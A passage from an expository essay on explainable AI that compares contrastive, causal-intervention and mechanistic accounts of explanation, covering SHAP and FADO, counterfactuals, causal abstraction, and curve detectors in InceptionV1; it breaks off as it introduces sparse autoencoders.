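Suppose the network outputs 7, and the user asks why. The software returns links to all ten output neurons. If she asks about the activation of one of them, she gets links to 30 hidden neurons and 30 weights. If she then asks about one hidden neuron, 1,568 links match her question, half to neurons and half to weights. They all tie for the top priority, zero, so the rule gives no reason to show her one before another. Each neuron link also has the same reason attached: "This lower layer neuron's activation participated in the computation of the questioned activation".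 Whichever link she asks about, she gets the equation for the hidden neuron's activation.

All 1,568 statements are true, but some explain nothing. Most of an image of a digit is blank background, where pixels usually have the value zero. The weights on those pixels took part in the computation but made no difference to the result, so they fail Overton's minimum condition. The list also doesn't tell the user why a weight has the value it has, because no link has a weight as its explanandum. Tuckey and colleagues say that a programmer could include the training procedure among the explanatory models, but they left it out of this example.

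Their second example is a solver for Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Suppose a program contains the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and that Ben is Cara's father, and the rule that if both are true, Ann is Cara's grandmother. A user enters the query "Is Ann Cara's grandmother?" and the solver answers yes. If the user asks why, the software gives an explanation that anybody can follow. It replies that the statement is the conclusion of a rule that the solver used. The solver used the rule because its conditions are true, and they are true because the program lists them as facts.

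However, this explanation does not exactly match what happened inside the computer. A Prolog solver starts from the query, looks for a rule whose conclusion matches it, and then tries to establish the rule's conditions, often abandoning attempts that fail. The software takes the record of a successful run and rearranges it into a tree of reasons. Tuckey and colleagues also simplified the example by using a run with no abandoned attempts. They acknowledge the difference and think it is acceptable. It seems acceptable for explaining why the answer is yes, since the tree contains everything the answer follows from. But the tree would be useless to a programmer who wanted to know why a query took an hour, because it leaves out the abandoned attempts, which would be most of the explanation.

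The explanation of the network helps almost nobody, even though it follows the computation step by step, while the explanation of the Prolog program is easy to understand despite departing from the computation. Both examples use the five categories, so the categories can't be the cause of this difference. Like MYCIN, the Prolog program has the advantage of using familiar terms, whereas nobody has said what the network's 30 hidden neurons stand for. If researchers could identify circuits, which are groups of neurons and connections that do a describable job, a programmer could enter those as entities instead of the neurons.

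### Why this rather than that

The obvious fix is to replace the zeros with sensible priorities. For instance, the software could rank the links to a neuron by how much each one added to its sum. That would rank blank pixels last, but it would also bring back feature attribution, one layer at a time, and the largest contribution may not be what the user is asking about.

Pragmatic accounts of explanation start from this problem. Bas van Fraassen, whose account Mattioli and colleagues summarise, analysed a why-question into three parts. The *topic* is the fact to be explained, such as that the network output 7. The *contrast class* contains the alternatives the questioner has in mind, which might be only 1 or all the other digits. The *relevance relation* determines what sort of thing counts as an answer. A user may want to hear about the shape of the pen strokes, and an engineer about weights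 or training images.

A contrast can change which neuron matters most. Suppose the user wants to know why the network output 7 rather than 1. As long as a higher sum always gives an output neuron a higher activation, the answer depends on the difference between two sums:

z₇ − z₁ = Σⱼ (w₇ⱼ − w₁ⱼ) hⱼ + (b₇ − b₁)

Here z₇ and z₁ are the sums for the two output neurons, hⱼ is the activation of hidden neuron j, w₇ⱼ and w₁ⱼ are its weights to the two output neurons, and b₇ and b₁ are their constants. If one hidden neuron has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3 to both output neurons, it adds 6 to each sum and nothing to the difference. If another has an activation of 1, a weight of 1 to the output neuron for 7 and a weight of −2 to the one for 1, it adds only 1 to the sum for 7 but 3 to the difference. Ranking the neurons by their contribution to the sum for 7 would put the first neuron above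 the second, even though the first doesn't help explain why the answer was 7 rather than 1.

The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought this distinction into XAI with a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been just as good a reason to do that.

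Miller also imagines a program that classifies arthropods. Spiders have eight legs, eight eyes and no wings, beetles have six legs, two eyes and two wings, and flies have six legs, five eyes and two wings. If the program labels an image a spider rather than a beetle, it is enough to mention the eight legs. If it labels one a beetle rather than a fly, a good answer has to mention the eyes, because both have six legs and two wings. Lipton argued that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer than plain ones because the answer can leave out everything the fact and the foil share.

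A contrastive answer differs from a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what change to the input would have changed the output. The contrastive answer "It has eight legs, and beetles have six" cites actual facts. The counterfactual "With six legs, it would have been labelled a beetle" is a further claim and may be false, since an animal with six legs, eight eyes and no wings matches neither description.

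Even with a foil, several answers usually remain. Spiders differ from beetles in legs, eyes and wings, and an explainer could mention any of these. Miller's survey found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two, and cognitive biases influence which ones. They also fit the explanation to what they think the other person already believes. The software of Tuckey and colleagues allows for conversation, but users must decide which of the 1,568 links to pursue, although they are the people least able to tell which are worth pursuing.

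Miller thinks that all why-questions have a foil, at least implicitly, but he reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They accept that people often ask why a thing has one property rather than another, why two things differ, or why one thing has changed. A rejected loan applicant might ask why the model rejected her rather than accepting her, why it accepted her neighbour, or why it accepted her last year. But they think that people also ask about plain facts, usually out of curiosity, and that a good answer then traces an unbroken chain of causes. This seems right, and it makes the long answers of Tuckey and colleagues look more reasonable. A student who wants to learn how a neural network computes anything may well want to follow the chain from pixels to output, though a user who is surprised that the model output a 7 does not.

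### Different recipients and the same facts

In *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021), Durán tries to combine these concerns in an account of what makes an explanation of medical AI scientific, while staying neutral between philosophical theories of explanation. His account requires specifying the explanans, the explanandum and the relation between them, considering who receives the explanation and in what context, and measuring its explanatory power in ways that involve people. The software of Tuckey and colleagues does well on structure, since every link records its explanans, its explanandum and a reason. It takes much less account of the recipient, because a doctor and a patient who ask the same question get the same list. It also has no measure of explanatory power.

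Durán also complains that people have long mistaken classifications for explanations. When a model labels a photograph of a mole "malignant", the label classifies the photograph but doesn't explain why the mole is malignant or why the model returned that label. This is compatible with Overton's view that kinds can explain entities, because in his scheme a kind explains some further property. The fact that the students added sulphuric acid helps explain why the pH fell, but not why the liquid in the bottle was sulphuric acid. Likewise, a doctor can cite malignancy to explain why a mole is growing, but not to explain the diagnosis.

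The same complaint applies to a simple stand-in for a complicated model, such as the one LIME fits. If the stand-in only returns the same labels as the model, it is a second classifier. According to Mattioli and colleagues, Durán therefore requires a formal link between the stand-in and the original, such as similarity or a part-by-part correspondence. The description of the digit classifier largely meets this requirement but is still of little use to most people, so the link can at best ensure that an explanation is true.

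Recipients of explanations in medicine have very different needs. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) write in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* that a physician needs enough causal detail to justify an intervention, whereas a patient needs an account in everyday language that relates symptoms to understandable causes. They think feature attribution may be enough for communicating a risk, but not for justifying a treatment. *Explainable AI* (2024) describes a study of what counts as an explanation in health AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which researchers question a panel of experts in several rounds. The panel said the answer depends on who is using the explanation and why, so the researchers proposed defining an explanation as an output that "assists the user to achieve his/her purpose".

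This definition goes too far, because a false explanation can still help a user. One panellist objected that an explanation should help the user understand how the AI reached its prediction, whatever she does with it afterwards. Miller takes a similar risk when he suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. Hempel called something that has every feature of an explanation except truth a *potential* explanation. Van Fraassen's three parts do not exclude such cases by themselves, since a questioner who believes in hexing could treat a witch's touch as relevant to why salt dissolves. It is safer to use the recipient's question only to choose among answers that are true of the model.

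Tuckey and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their interface is text in a terminal, their priorities are fixed numbers, and a person could learn the whole algorithm without coming to trust or understand an output. Most importantly, they ran no user study. They assumed that lay users would respond better to scientific explanations than to AI-specific ones, and they say this assumption needs evidence.

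Neither of their main sources provides it. Overton studied what scientists write for other scientists in a prestigious journal. Miller deliberately focused on everyday explanations of particular events, which he distinguishes from scientific explanations of general relationships. Later experiments have tested other kinds of explanation on users. But a fair test of this framework would need a comparison group who could also ask follow-up questions, without the five categories. Otherwise, any benefit might come from being able to ask again.

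## Causal explanation by intervention

The philosopher James Woodward holds that explaining an event means finding what makes a difference to it. A good explanation lets us say what would have happened if things had been different and, at least in principle, lets us control the result. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts this account. Overton's minimum condition also refers to what would have been different, but Woodward adds that the difference must come from an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves the rest of the system to respond as it normally would. For example, low barometer readings and storms go together, but pushing the needle down would not start a storm, so the reading does not explain the storm.

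Testing explanations by intervention deals with the counterexamples to the deductive account. Sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp leaves the pole as it was. Salt dissolves whether or not a witch touches it. The same test works inside a network. The node with inputs 4 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −1 has an activation of 1. If an engineer changes the first weight to 0.75, the activation rises to 2. If she overwrites the activation with 2, the weight stays at 0.5. So the weight helps explain the activation and not the other way round, although one can deduce either from the other. A weight that multiplies a zero does not help explain the activation, because changing the weight leaves the activation the same.

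Changing one input is sometimes not enough to change a network's output. The majority networks return 1 for the input (1,1,1), and they would return 0 only if at least two of the inputs were 0. An explanation in Woodward's sense therefore has to cover combinations of changes, as the rule "any two are enough" does.

An account based on interventions also requires us to specify what we are changing. Suppose a lender's model predicts that an applicant will default. Her employer could raise her salary, a clerk could type a higher salary into the form, or an engineer could overwrite one of the model's activations. These are interventions on the world, on the model's input and on the model's internals, and each can have a different result. A raise might make her more likely to repay without changing the model's prediction, if the model ignores salaries.

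### Changing the world

Ice cream sales and drownings rise together because warm weather increases both, as Buijsman (2023) notes in *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning*. The weather is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Suppose a coastguard trains a model to predict drownings from ice cream sales and several other measurements, but not temperature. The model will probably rely on the sales, because they indicate how warm the day is. An attribution method will then correctly give the sales a high score, even though closing the ice cream stalls would not prevent any drownings.

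If the coastguard adds temperature to the inputs, the model may stop relying on sales, and the score for sales may drop to nearly zero. But adding inputs can also introduce misleading scores. The number of ambulances at the beach could get a high score because it predicts drownings very well, even though keeping ambulances away would not prevent any drownings.

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, measured how far Shapley scores differ from causal effects. They defined the effect of a variable Xᵢ on an outcome Y as

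τᵢ = ( E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)] ) / σ_Y

where E stands for the average, "do" marks an intervention, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome. They rescaled every variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. So the formula compares the average outcome if somebody set the variable one standard deviation above its mean with the average outcome if they set it one below.

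The effect of an intervention is hard to calculate from a table of past records, which usually contains no interventions. Buijsman quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that any causal conclusion from observation alone rests on some untested causal assumption. Tests of statistical independence cannot show which of two variables causes the other from their correlation alone, but they sometimes can when there is a third variable. For example, rain and the use of a sprinkler might be unrelated overall but strongly related on days when the lawn is wet, since a wet lawn without rain points to the sprinkler. This pattern suggests that the wetness is a *collider*, or common effect, of rain and the sprinkler.

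FADO is a neural network trained to find such traces. Flaxman and colleagues generated artificial data tables from causal systems they designed, so they knew the true effect of every variable. They trained FADO to predict those effects from the data alone, then compared its predictions with SHAP scores for a model that predicted the outcome. The table below gives averages over 50 artificial systems of each kind.

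| Variable | True effect | SHAP | FADO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causes the outcome directly | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Causes the outcome only through another measured variable | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Shares a measured cause with the outcome | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Is an effect of the outcome | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Is a common effect of the outcome and another variable | 0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

SHAP gave the same score, 0.52, to a cause of the outcome and to an effect of it. It gave the indirect cause a score near zero, because the model could predict the outcome from the variable in between. The low score in the third row is an example of the coastguard's second case, in which the model's inputs also include the confounder.

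In a broader test with 500 new artificial systems in each of eight settings, the correlation with true effects ranged from 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP scores and from 0.79 to 0.98 for FADO. Correlating each variable with the outcome did at least as well as SHAP in all eight settings.

SHAP was never meant to estimate these effects, so its low figures are a reason not to use its scores to decide what to change, but they are not evidence that it describes a model badly. FADO's high figures should be discounted somewhat, because it was tested on the same general kinds of systems it was trained on. It did worst where the data fit several causal systems equally well, for instance because of a hidden confounder. In such cases its estimate tends towards an average of the effects in those systems, weighted by how common each kind was in training.

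Results on real data were mixed. In one marketing experiment, a retailer sent an e-mail to randomly chosen customers and recorded who then visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column containing the record of visits plus random noise. SHAP ranked this column first, and FADO gave it an effect of 1.03, although changing this column cannot change who visited. FADO also estimated the e-mail's effect as −0.01, while the trial's estimate was 0.22. Across 124 other randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. This test is easier because random assignment removes confounding, and simply comparing the two groups gives the measured effect.

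FADO therefore seems useful for deciding which experiments to run, but it cannot replace them. It also does not analyze the lender's or the coastguard's model, so even perfect estimates would explain defaults and drownings rather than the models' predictions.

### Changing the input

Intervening on a model's input is much easier. Anyone who can run the model can change one number on the form, leave the others alone and see what the model outputs. She needs no assumptions about confounders, since she sets every input herself.

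Counterfactual explanations report the results of such changes. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues proposed computing them by searching for an altered input x′ that is close to the actual input x but produces a desired output y′. The search minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, d measures the distance between the two inputs, and λ sets how much a wrong output counts against a large change. The computer starts near x, repeatedly adjusts x′ to reduce the total, and increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. The explanation then lists the differences between x and x′.

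Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant's income plus twice her savings is at least 60,000. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and savings of 5,000 reaches only 50,000. The model would have approved her with an income of 50,000, with savings of 10,000, or with an income of 44,000 and savings of 8,000. All three statements are true at once because each describes a different change. Most models have a great many such points along the boundary between approval and rejection.

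Which one the search returns depends on how it measures distance. If it adds up the changes, saving 5,000 more is closest. If each unit of savings counts three times as much as a unit of income, earning 10,000 more is closest. Like the baseline in attribution, the distance measure is a choice that users may never see. But the statement "with savings of 10,000, the model would have approved you" is true whichever measure produced it, whereas an attribution score means little without its baseline.

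Counterfactuals also show directly that a particular change would alter the output, which attribution scores do not. But one counterfactual reveals very little of the rule. The applicant learns that savings of 10,000 would have been enough, but not that her savings count twice as much as her income.

A counterfactual can also be true of a model but bad advice for the applicant. Suppose another lender's model uses income and years in the current job, and it would have approved an applicant if her income had been higher. She takes a better-paid job, which resets her years in the current job to zero, and the model rejects her again. The counterfactual changed only her income, but taking the new job changed both inputs. For this reason Karimi (2026), in *Position*, recommends building the causal relations between input features into counterfactual explanations, as he and his colleagues had done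 in earlier work. This requires knowledge of the world as well as access to the model, so the difficulties with confounders return.

### Changing the internals

The two majority networks return the same output for every input, so no counterfactual about inputs can distinguish them. They differ in their intermediate steps, where network A computes the sum t = a + b and network B computes the products ab, ac and bc.

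*Causal abstraction* states precisely what such an experiment should show. Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables with a rule for each one that calculates its value from other variables. By this definition a neural network is a causal model whose variables are its nodes. So is a short algorithm, such as "add a and b, then add c and check whether the total is at least 2". In the simplest case, one matches each variable in the algorithm with its own group of nodes in the network, and writes a translation from the activations of that group to values of the variable. Some nodes may be left over. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

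τ( Run(L with intervention i) ) = Run( H with intervention ω(i) )

for every intervention i that the translation covers. L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's values, and ω translates interventions in the same way. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

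Groups of nodes are necessary because a single node may not carry a variable's whole value. One example in Geiger and colleagues is a small network that determines, among other things, whether two numbers x₁ and x₂ are equal. One node computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero. Both nodes are therefore at zero if the numbers are equal, and exactly one is above zero if they differ. A zero at the first node could mean that the numbers are equal or that x₂ is larger, so only the two nodes together correspond to the variable "same or different".

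The usual way to test such a match is an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on one input and records the group's activations. She then runs it on another input, overwrites the same group with the recorded activations, and lets the later layers finish the computation. She does the same to the corresponding variable in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree. Because the copied activations come from a real run, they are values that the network actually produces for that group.

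A researcher can test the hypothesis that a majority network computes a + b and then adds c by copying the sum from one run into another. The run she alters has the input (0,0,1), for which the correct output is 0. If the hypothesis is right, copying the sum from a run with a = 1 and b = 0 should change the total from 1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1. In network A, she copies the node for t. In network B, she copies the node for ab, the only node that depends on a and b alone.

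| a and b in the run copied from | Output the hypothesis predicts | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row refutes the hypothesis for network B. The product of 1 and 0 is 0, so the researcher has overwritten a zero with a zero. The other two rows are consistent with the hypothesis, so the result of the test depends on which runs the researcher chooses.

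The hypothesis would fail whichever nodes she copied. For the input (1,0,0), all three products in network B are zero, as they are for (0,0,0). The layer therefore cannot distinguish a sum of 1 from a sum of 0, so no combination of its nodes could represent that sum. The two networks have identical Shapley values and identical counterfactuals, but a single interchange intervention separates them.

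### Finding the variables in a trained network

Training rarely produces a separate node, or group of nodes, for each variable in an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier experiments on a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are identical in both pairs or different in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. The experimenters found no groups of nodes that behaved like the two intermediate results, but after rotating the coordinates of a layer, they found weighted sums of activations that did.

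They found the rotation with *distributed alignment search*. This method starts with an arbitrary rotation, performs many interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates, and adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. *Interchange intervention accuracy* measures success as the percentage of interventions held back for testing in which the outputs agree.

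In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was introduced first or second, then outputs the other person's name. If the researchers copy this variable from a text in which the second person is the giver into one in which the first person is, the output should switch from the second name to the first.

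They also allowed the map between activations and variables to be a neural network, rather than only a rotation of the coordinates. With a sufficiently complex map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent, even for untrained versions of Pythia with random weights. A network with random weights cannot do the task, so its agreement with the algorithm must depend heavily on the map.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

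Sutter and colleagues proved that this result extends beyond Pythia, and that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, under some fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. For each possible output, every layer must have at least one pattern of activations that leads to it. The network must be large enough, and its layers must come in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables. Different inputs must also produce different activations in every layer.

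The last condition explains most of the result. If every input produces a unique pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated map can use the pattern to identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and set new activations that make the later layers produce the required output. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to keep the inputs distinguishable. Neither majority network meets this condition. Network B turns both (0,0,0) and (1,0,0) into three zeros, and network A gives the same t and c for (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). The theorem therefore does not change the verdict on these networks, but it may apply to large language models, which discard much less information about their inputs.

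A further experiment shows how this could mislead a researcher. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on a pair-matching task. When they allowed only linear maps, such as rotations, the obvious algorithm agreed well with the earlier layers but much less well with the third. More complex maps gave nearly perfect agreement in every layer, which removed the difference that a researcher might have taken to show where the network stores its intermediate results. Agreement exceeded 80 per cent even for a network with random weights.

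One reply is to allow only linear maps. A good reason for this restriction is that each node in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of activations, so the layer can easily use information that a weighted sum can pick out. The Pythia results give the idea some support. With a linear map, agreement came close to perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did.

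But Sutter and colleagues admit that they have no principled argument for linear maps to support this impression. Agreement under a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task. Some networks also seem to store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention that small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. They knew of no similar case in a large pretrained language model, but a method that allows only linear maps is unlikely to find one.

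Geiger and colleagues prefer a different reply. They accept the theorem and are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. A researcher can use the map to work out exactly which changes to the network will have the effects that the algorithm predicts, and Woodward's account seems to require nothing more. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. We want to know what a network will do with untried inputs, and a match helps only if it still holds for them. If a child really solves the matching task by comparing each pair, she should be able to do it with arrows after learning it with faces.

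Researchers can test this reply. Sutter and colleagues fitted the map for the Pythia task on one set of names and tested it on different names, and agreement was low. The map had evidently captured something about those particular names rather than a general way of finding the recipient. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle new variants of a task.

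Testing on new kinds of input seems better than a blanket ban on non-linear maps, because a linear map that has learned the task itself can fail the test and a non-linear map that has not can pass. It is less clear how different the new inputs must be from those used to fit the map. Many of the complex maps in Sutter and colleagues did well on test cases that resembled the ones used to fit them. A sensible minimum would be to repeat every analysis on the same network with random weights. If the match is just as good there, it is not evidence of anything the network has learned.

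If we accept this reply, interventions alone no longer settle which explanation is right. Woodward's account provides a way to test claims about given variables, but most of the problem in a trained network is deciding which patterns of activation should count as variables, and the account doesn't cover that.

### Is all explanation of AI causal?

Karimi goes further and argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". Researchers often blame their disagreements on the lack of a correct answer to compare explanations with. He replies that the system's true causal model is the correct answer, and that the field has hardly tried to find it.

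He sorts the purposes of XAI into six questions: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate the data, how a model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a particular decision, and why the decision would have differed with another input. He then offers two theorems. The first is that anyone with the true causal model can answer all six questions completely. The second is that anyone whose causal model differs from the true one will get at least one wrong.

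The theorems largely restate Karimi's definition and assumptions. He defines a complete and accurate answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, so the true causal model supplies such answers by definition. For the other theorem, he assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which is almost the conclusion itself. He anticipates the charge of circularity and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, which statisticians use as a theoretical limit even though they can seldom build it. This is a fair defence of the definition as an ideal to aim for, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks for an explanation is asking for that ideal.

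Some questions can be answered without causal knowledge. A bank that wants to know whether its data contain a cluster of unusual applicants needs a description of the data, and a causal model with every cause wrong could still describe the data correctly. Karimi concedes that correlations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on its purpose. He also reports the objection that people reason about objects and forces in ways that are hard to express as equations between variables.

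Karimi says that questions about the data concern the causal model of the world, while questions about internal mechanisms concern the causal model of the trained system. But his theorems refer to a single "true" causal model, that of the process that generated the data. Even if we knew exactly why people default on loans, we would not know from that whether a lender's network adds or multiplies its inputs.

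His proposal is most convincing for questions about what would happen if something changed. Many disputes about XAI methods, such as the one over clothing weight at the clinic, become simpler once each side says what it would change and in which system.

For a network's internals, however, engineers already have the true causal model in the weights and the rule for each node. Karimi recognises that this model is far too large for anyone to follow and calls for causal abstractions that people can understand. He doesn't discuss what to do when several abstractions pass the same intervention tests, although the results of Sutter and colleagues make that the harder question.

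## Mechanistic explanation by parts and their organisation

Woodward's account needs variables to start from, and finding them is much like the difficulty biologists faced in identifying the parts of an organism. Philosophers who studied how biologists did this developed a further account of explanation. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published one version in 2000, and William Bechtel and his co-authors developed another. In both versions, a description of the *mechanism* behind a phenomenon covers its entities, their activities, and the organisation through which those activities produce the phenomenon.

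The heart's entities, for example, include chambers and valves, and its activities include contracting, opening and closing. Organisation covers where the parts are and when they act. A heart whose valves opened at the wrong moments would circulate very little blood, even if the valves were undamaged. A doctor who knows that exercise and certain drugs raise blood flow has causal knowledge in Woodward's sense, but she may not know that the heart has valves.

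Parts can have mechanisms of their own. A heart chamber contracts because its muscle cells contract, and they contract because of what their proteins do. People in a field stop at the level where they see no need to go further, so a cardiologist can leave out particle physics.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) draws on Bechtel's work for three steps in discovering mechanisms. *Decomposition* breaks the phenomenon into subtasks, or the system into physical parts. For example, if blood travels in one direction, something must push it and something must stop it flowing back. *Localisation* assigns each subtask to a part and requires evidence that the part performs it. Scientists often infer that a part exists long before anyone observes it. *Recomposition*, which Bechtel and Abrahamsen treat as optional, builds a working model from the supposed parts to see whether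 it behaves like the original system.

### Studying networks as organisms

Kästner and Crook argue that once AI systems are complex enough, researchers should investigate them as biologists investigate organisms. Engineers choose a network's architecture, but training determines what its components do, usually in ways the engineers cannot predict. Kästner and Crook call the work of discovering what the components do *mechanistic interpretability*. They criticise piecemeal methods, which each detect one kind of information, much as an EEG records the brain's electrical activity but not its anatomy.

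Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When shown an apple with a paper label reading "phone", CLIP classifies it as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. A heatmap could highlight the label but would not explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the apple. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook say this discovery made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

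They somewhat overstate what the neurons explain. A neuron that responds to both phones and the word "phone" shows how writing can influence the classification, but not why a small label outweighs a whole apple. Anyone who suspected the problem could also have tested for it with a handwritten label, without knowing about these neurons, but knowing about them gives a good reason to suspect it.

Rabiza makes the same case as Kästner and Crook, using the vocabulary of mechanisms to describe an image classifier. The mechanism starts when the network receives an image and its trained weights are in place. Its entities, such as neurons and layers, then carry out activities such as multiplying, adding and discarding negative values. The mechanism finishes when the last layer turns its sums into a probability for each class. This shows that the vocabulary fits, but one could describe any computer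 program similarly. The strategy requires finding parts that nobody had listed beforehand.

### How curve detectors work

The fullest demonstration dates from 2020 and 2021, when a team at OpenAI studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. InceptionV1 is *convolutional*, meaning it slides small grids of weights across an image, so it responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. The team calls each such pattern detector a "neuron" and counts it as one neuron across all positions in the image.

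Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) noticed ten neurons in an early layer that seemed to respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responded most strongly to curves facing a different way. The researchers set out the evidence in *Zoom In* and a companion article, *Curve Detectors*. They repeatedly adjusted an image to raise a neuron's activation as far as possible, a technique called *feature visualisation*. The result was a curve every time, even when they rewarded the procedure for producing varied images.

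Such an image is an extreme case, so the researchers also looked at how one of the ten neurons responded to ordinary photographs. Many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. One of the researchers, Nick Cammarata, sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. These groups matched different levels of activation well. Simple drawings of curves, which contained no clocks, raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. When the researchers rotated a curve, one neuron's activation fell as the next one's rose.

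The evidence that the neurons respond *only* to curves is less clear. Full and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the studied neuron's total output across the dataset. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest mainly to labelling errors and noisy images, and supports this with pictures that activated the neuron, in which faint curves often appear. But a viewer who expects curves may see them where there are none. Cammarata looked at so many that he started to get afterimages and could not always tell whether a faint curve was real.

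To learn how the network builds the curve detectors, the researchers grouped the neurons of the first five layers into families by what each responded to, and examined the weights between one family and the next. The earliest family consists of *Gabor filters*, which respond to edges at a particular angle. The network combines their outputs into rough line detectors, then combines these into better line detectors and early curve detectors, and then combines those into the ten full curve detectors.

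The weights show how each step works. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a full one facing the same way, and the large positive weights form the shape of the curve. The later neuron therefore activates most when the early detector responds at many points along such a curve. The same design recurs at every angle, so anyone who understands one detector can largely work out the other nine.

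Olah and colleagues use the term *circuit* for a set of internal features and the weights that connect them. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its procedure can be described in a few sentences. Nobody designed the circuit as a separate module, and no single weight or attribution score would reveal it. However, the researchers used attribution to see which earlier neurons had activated a later one, so it helped them find the mechanism, as Boge and Mosig would expect.

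### Building the circuit by hand

For the recomposition step, Chris Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of an empty network according to this description. The copy included hundreds of neurons over five layers, according to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then showed both networks the same drawings of curves (*Curve Circuits*, 2021). The hand-made neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of sizes and angles, but they lacked the trained neurons' ability to ignore differences in colour and texture.

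In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls writing weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems". It is harder to meet than giving a plausible explanation, because a vague description does not determine 50,000 numbers. The copy shows that the described procedure is enough to detect curves in drawings. The copy alone does not show that InceptionV1 uses the same procedure, just as the matching outputs of the two majority networks do not show that they take the same steps. The evidence is stronger when the copy is combined with the weights of the original network, where the researchers had first found the procedure.

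The description is also incomplete. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. *Curve Detectors* reports that barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The account of lines combining into curves gives no reason to expect this sensitivity, and an engineer worried about manipulated images would care about it more than about the neurons' normal behaviour.

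Olah gives an example from a later stage of InceptionV1, where removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. Such an experiment, called an *ablation*, supports a claim about what the component contributes to the network's final output as well as what activates it.

Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. He added that no one fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

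Kästner and Crook hope that results like these will carry over from one network to another, which would make the effort more worthwhile. The evidence for curves is encouraging. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined an image model with a very different architecture and found colour-contrast detectors that fed into line detectors, which fed into curve detectors. But lines and curves are the features one would most expect networks to share, since nearly any system that recognises objects needs them.

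### When one neuron responds to several things

Neurons often make poor parts because they can be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several different things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them is involved in 25 possible relationships, so nobody can interpret it by itself.

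A likely reason is that networks represent more internal features than they have neurons. Each internal feature then corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations, and several directions share the same neurons. This arrangement is known as *superposition*. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that tries to recover the directions. It approximates the activations x of a layer by a sum

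x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

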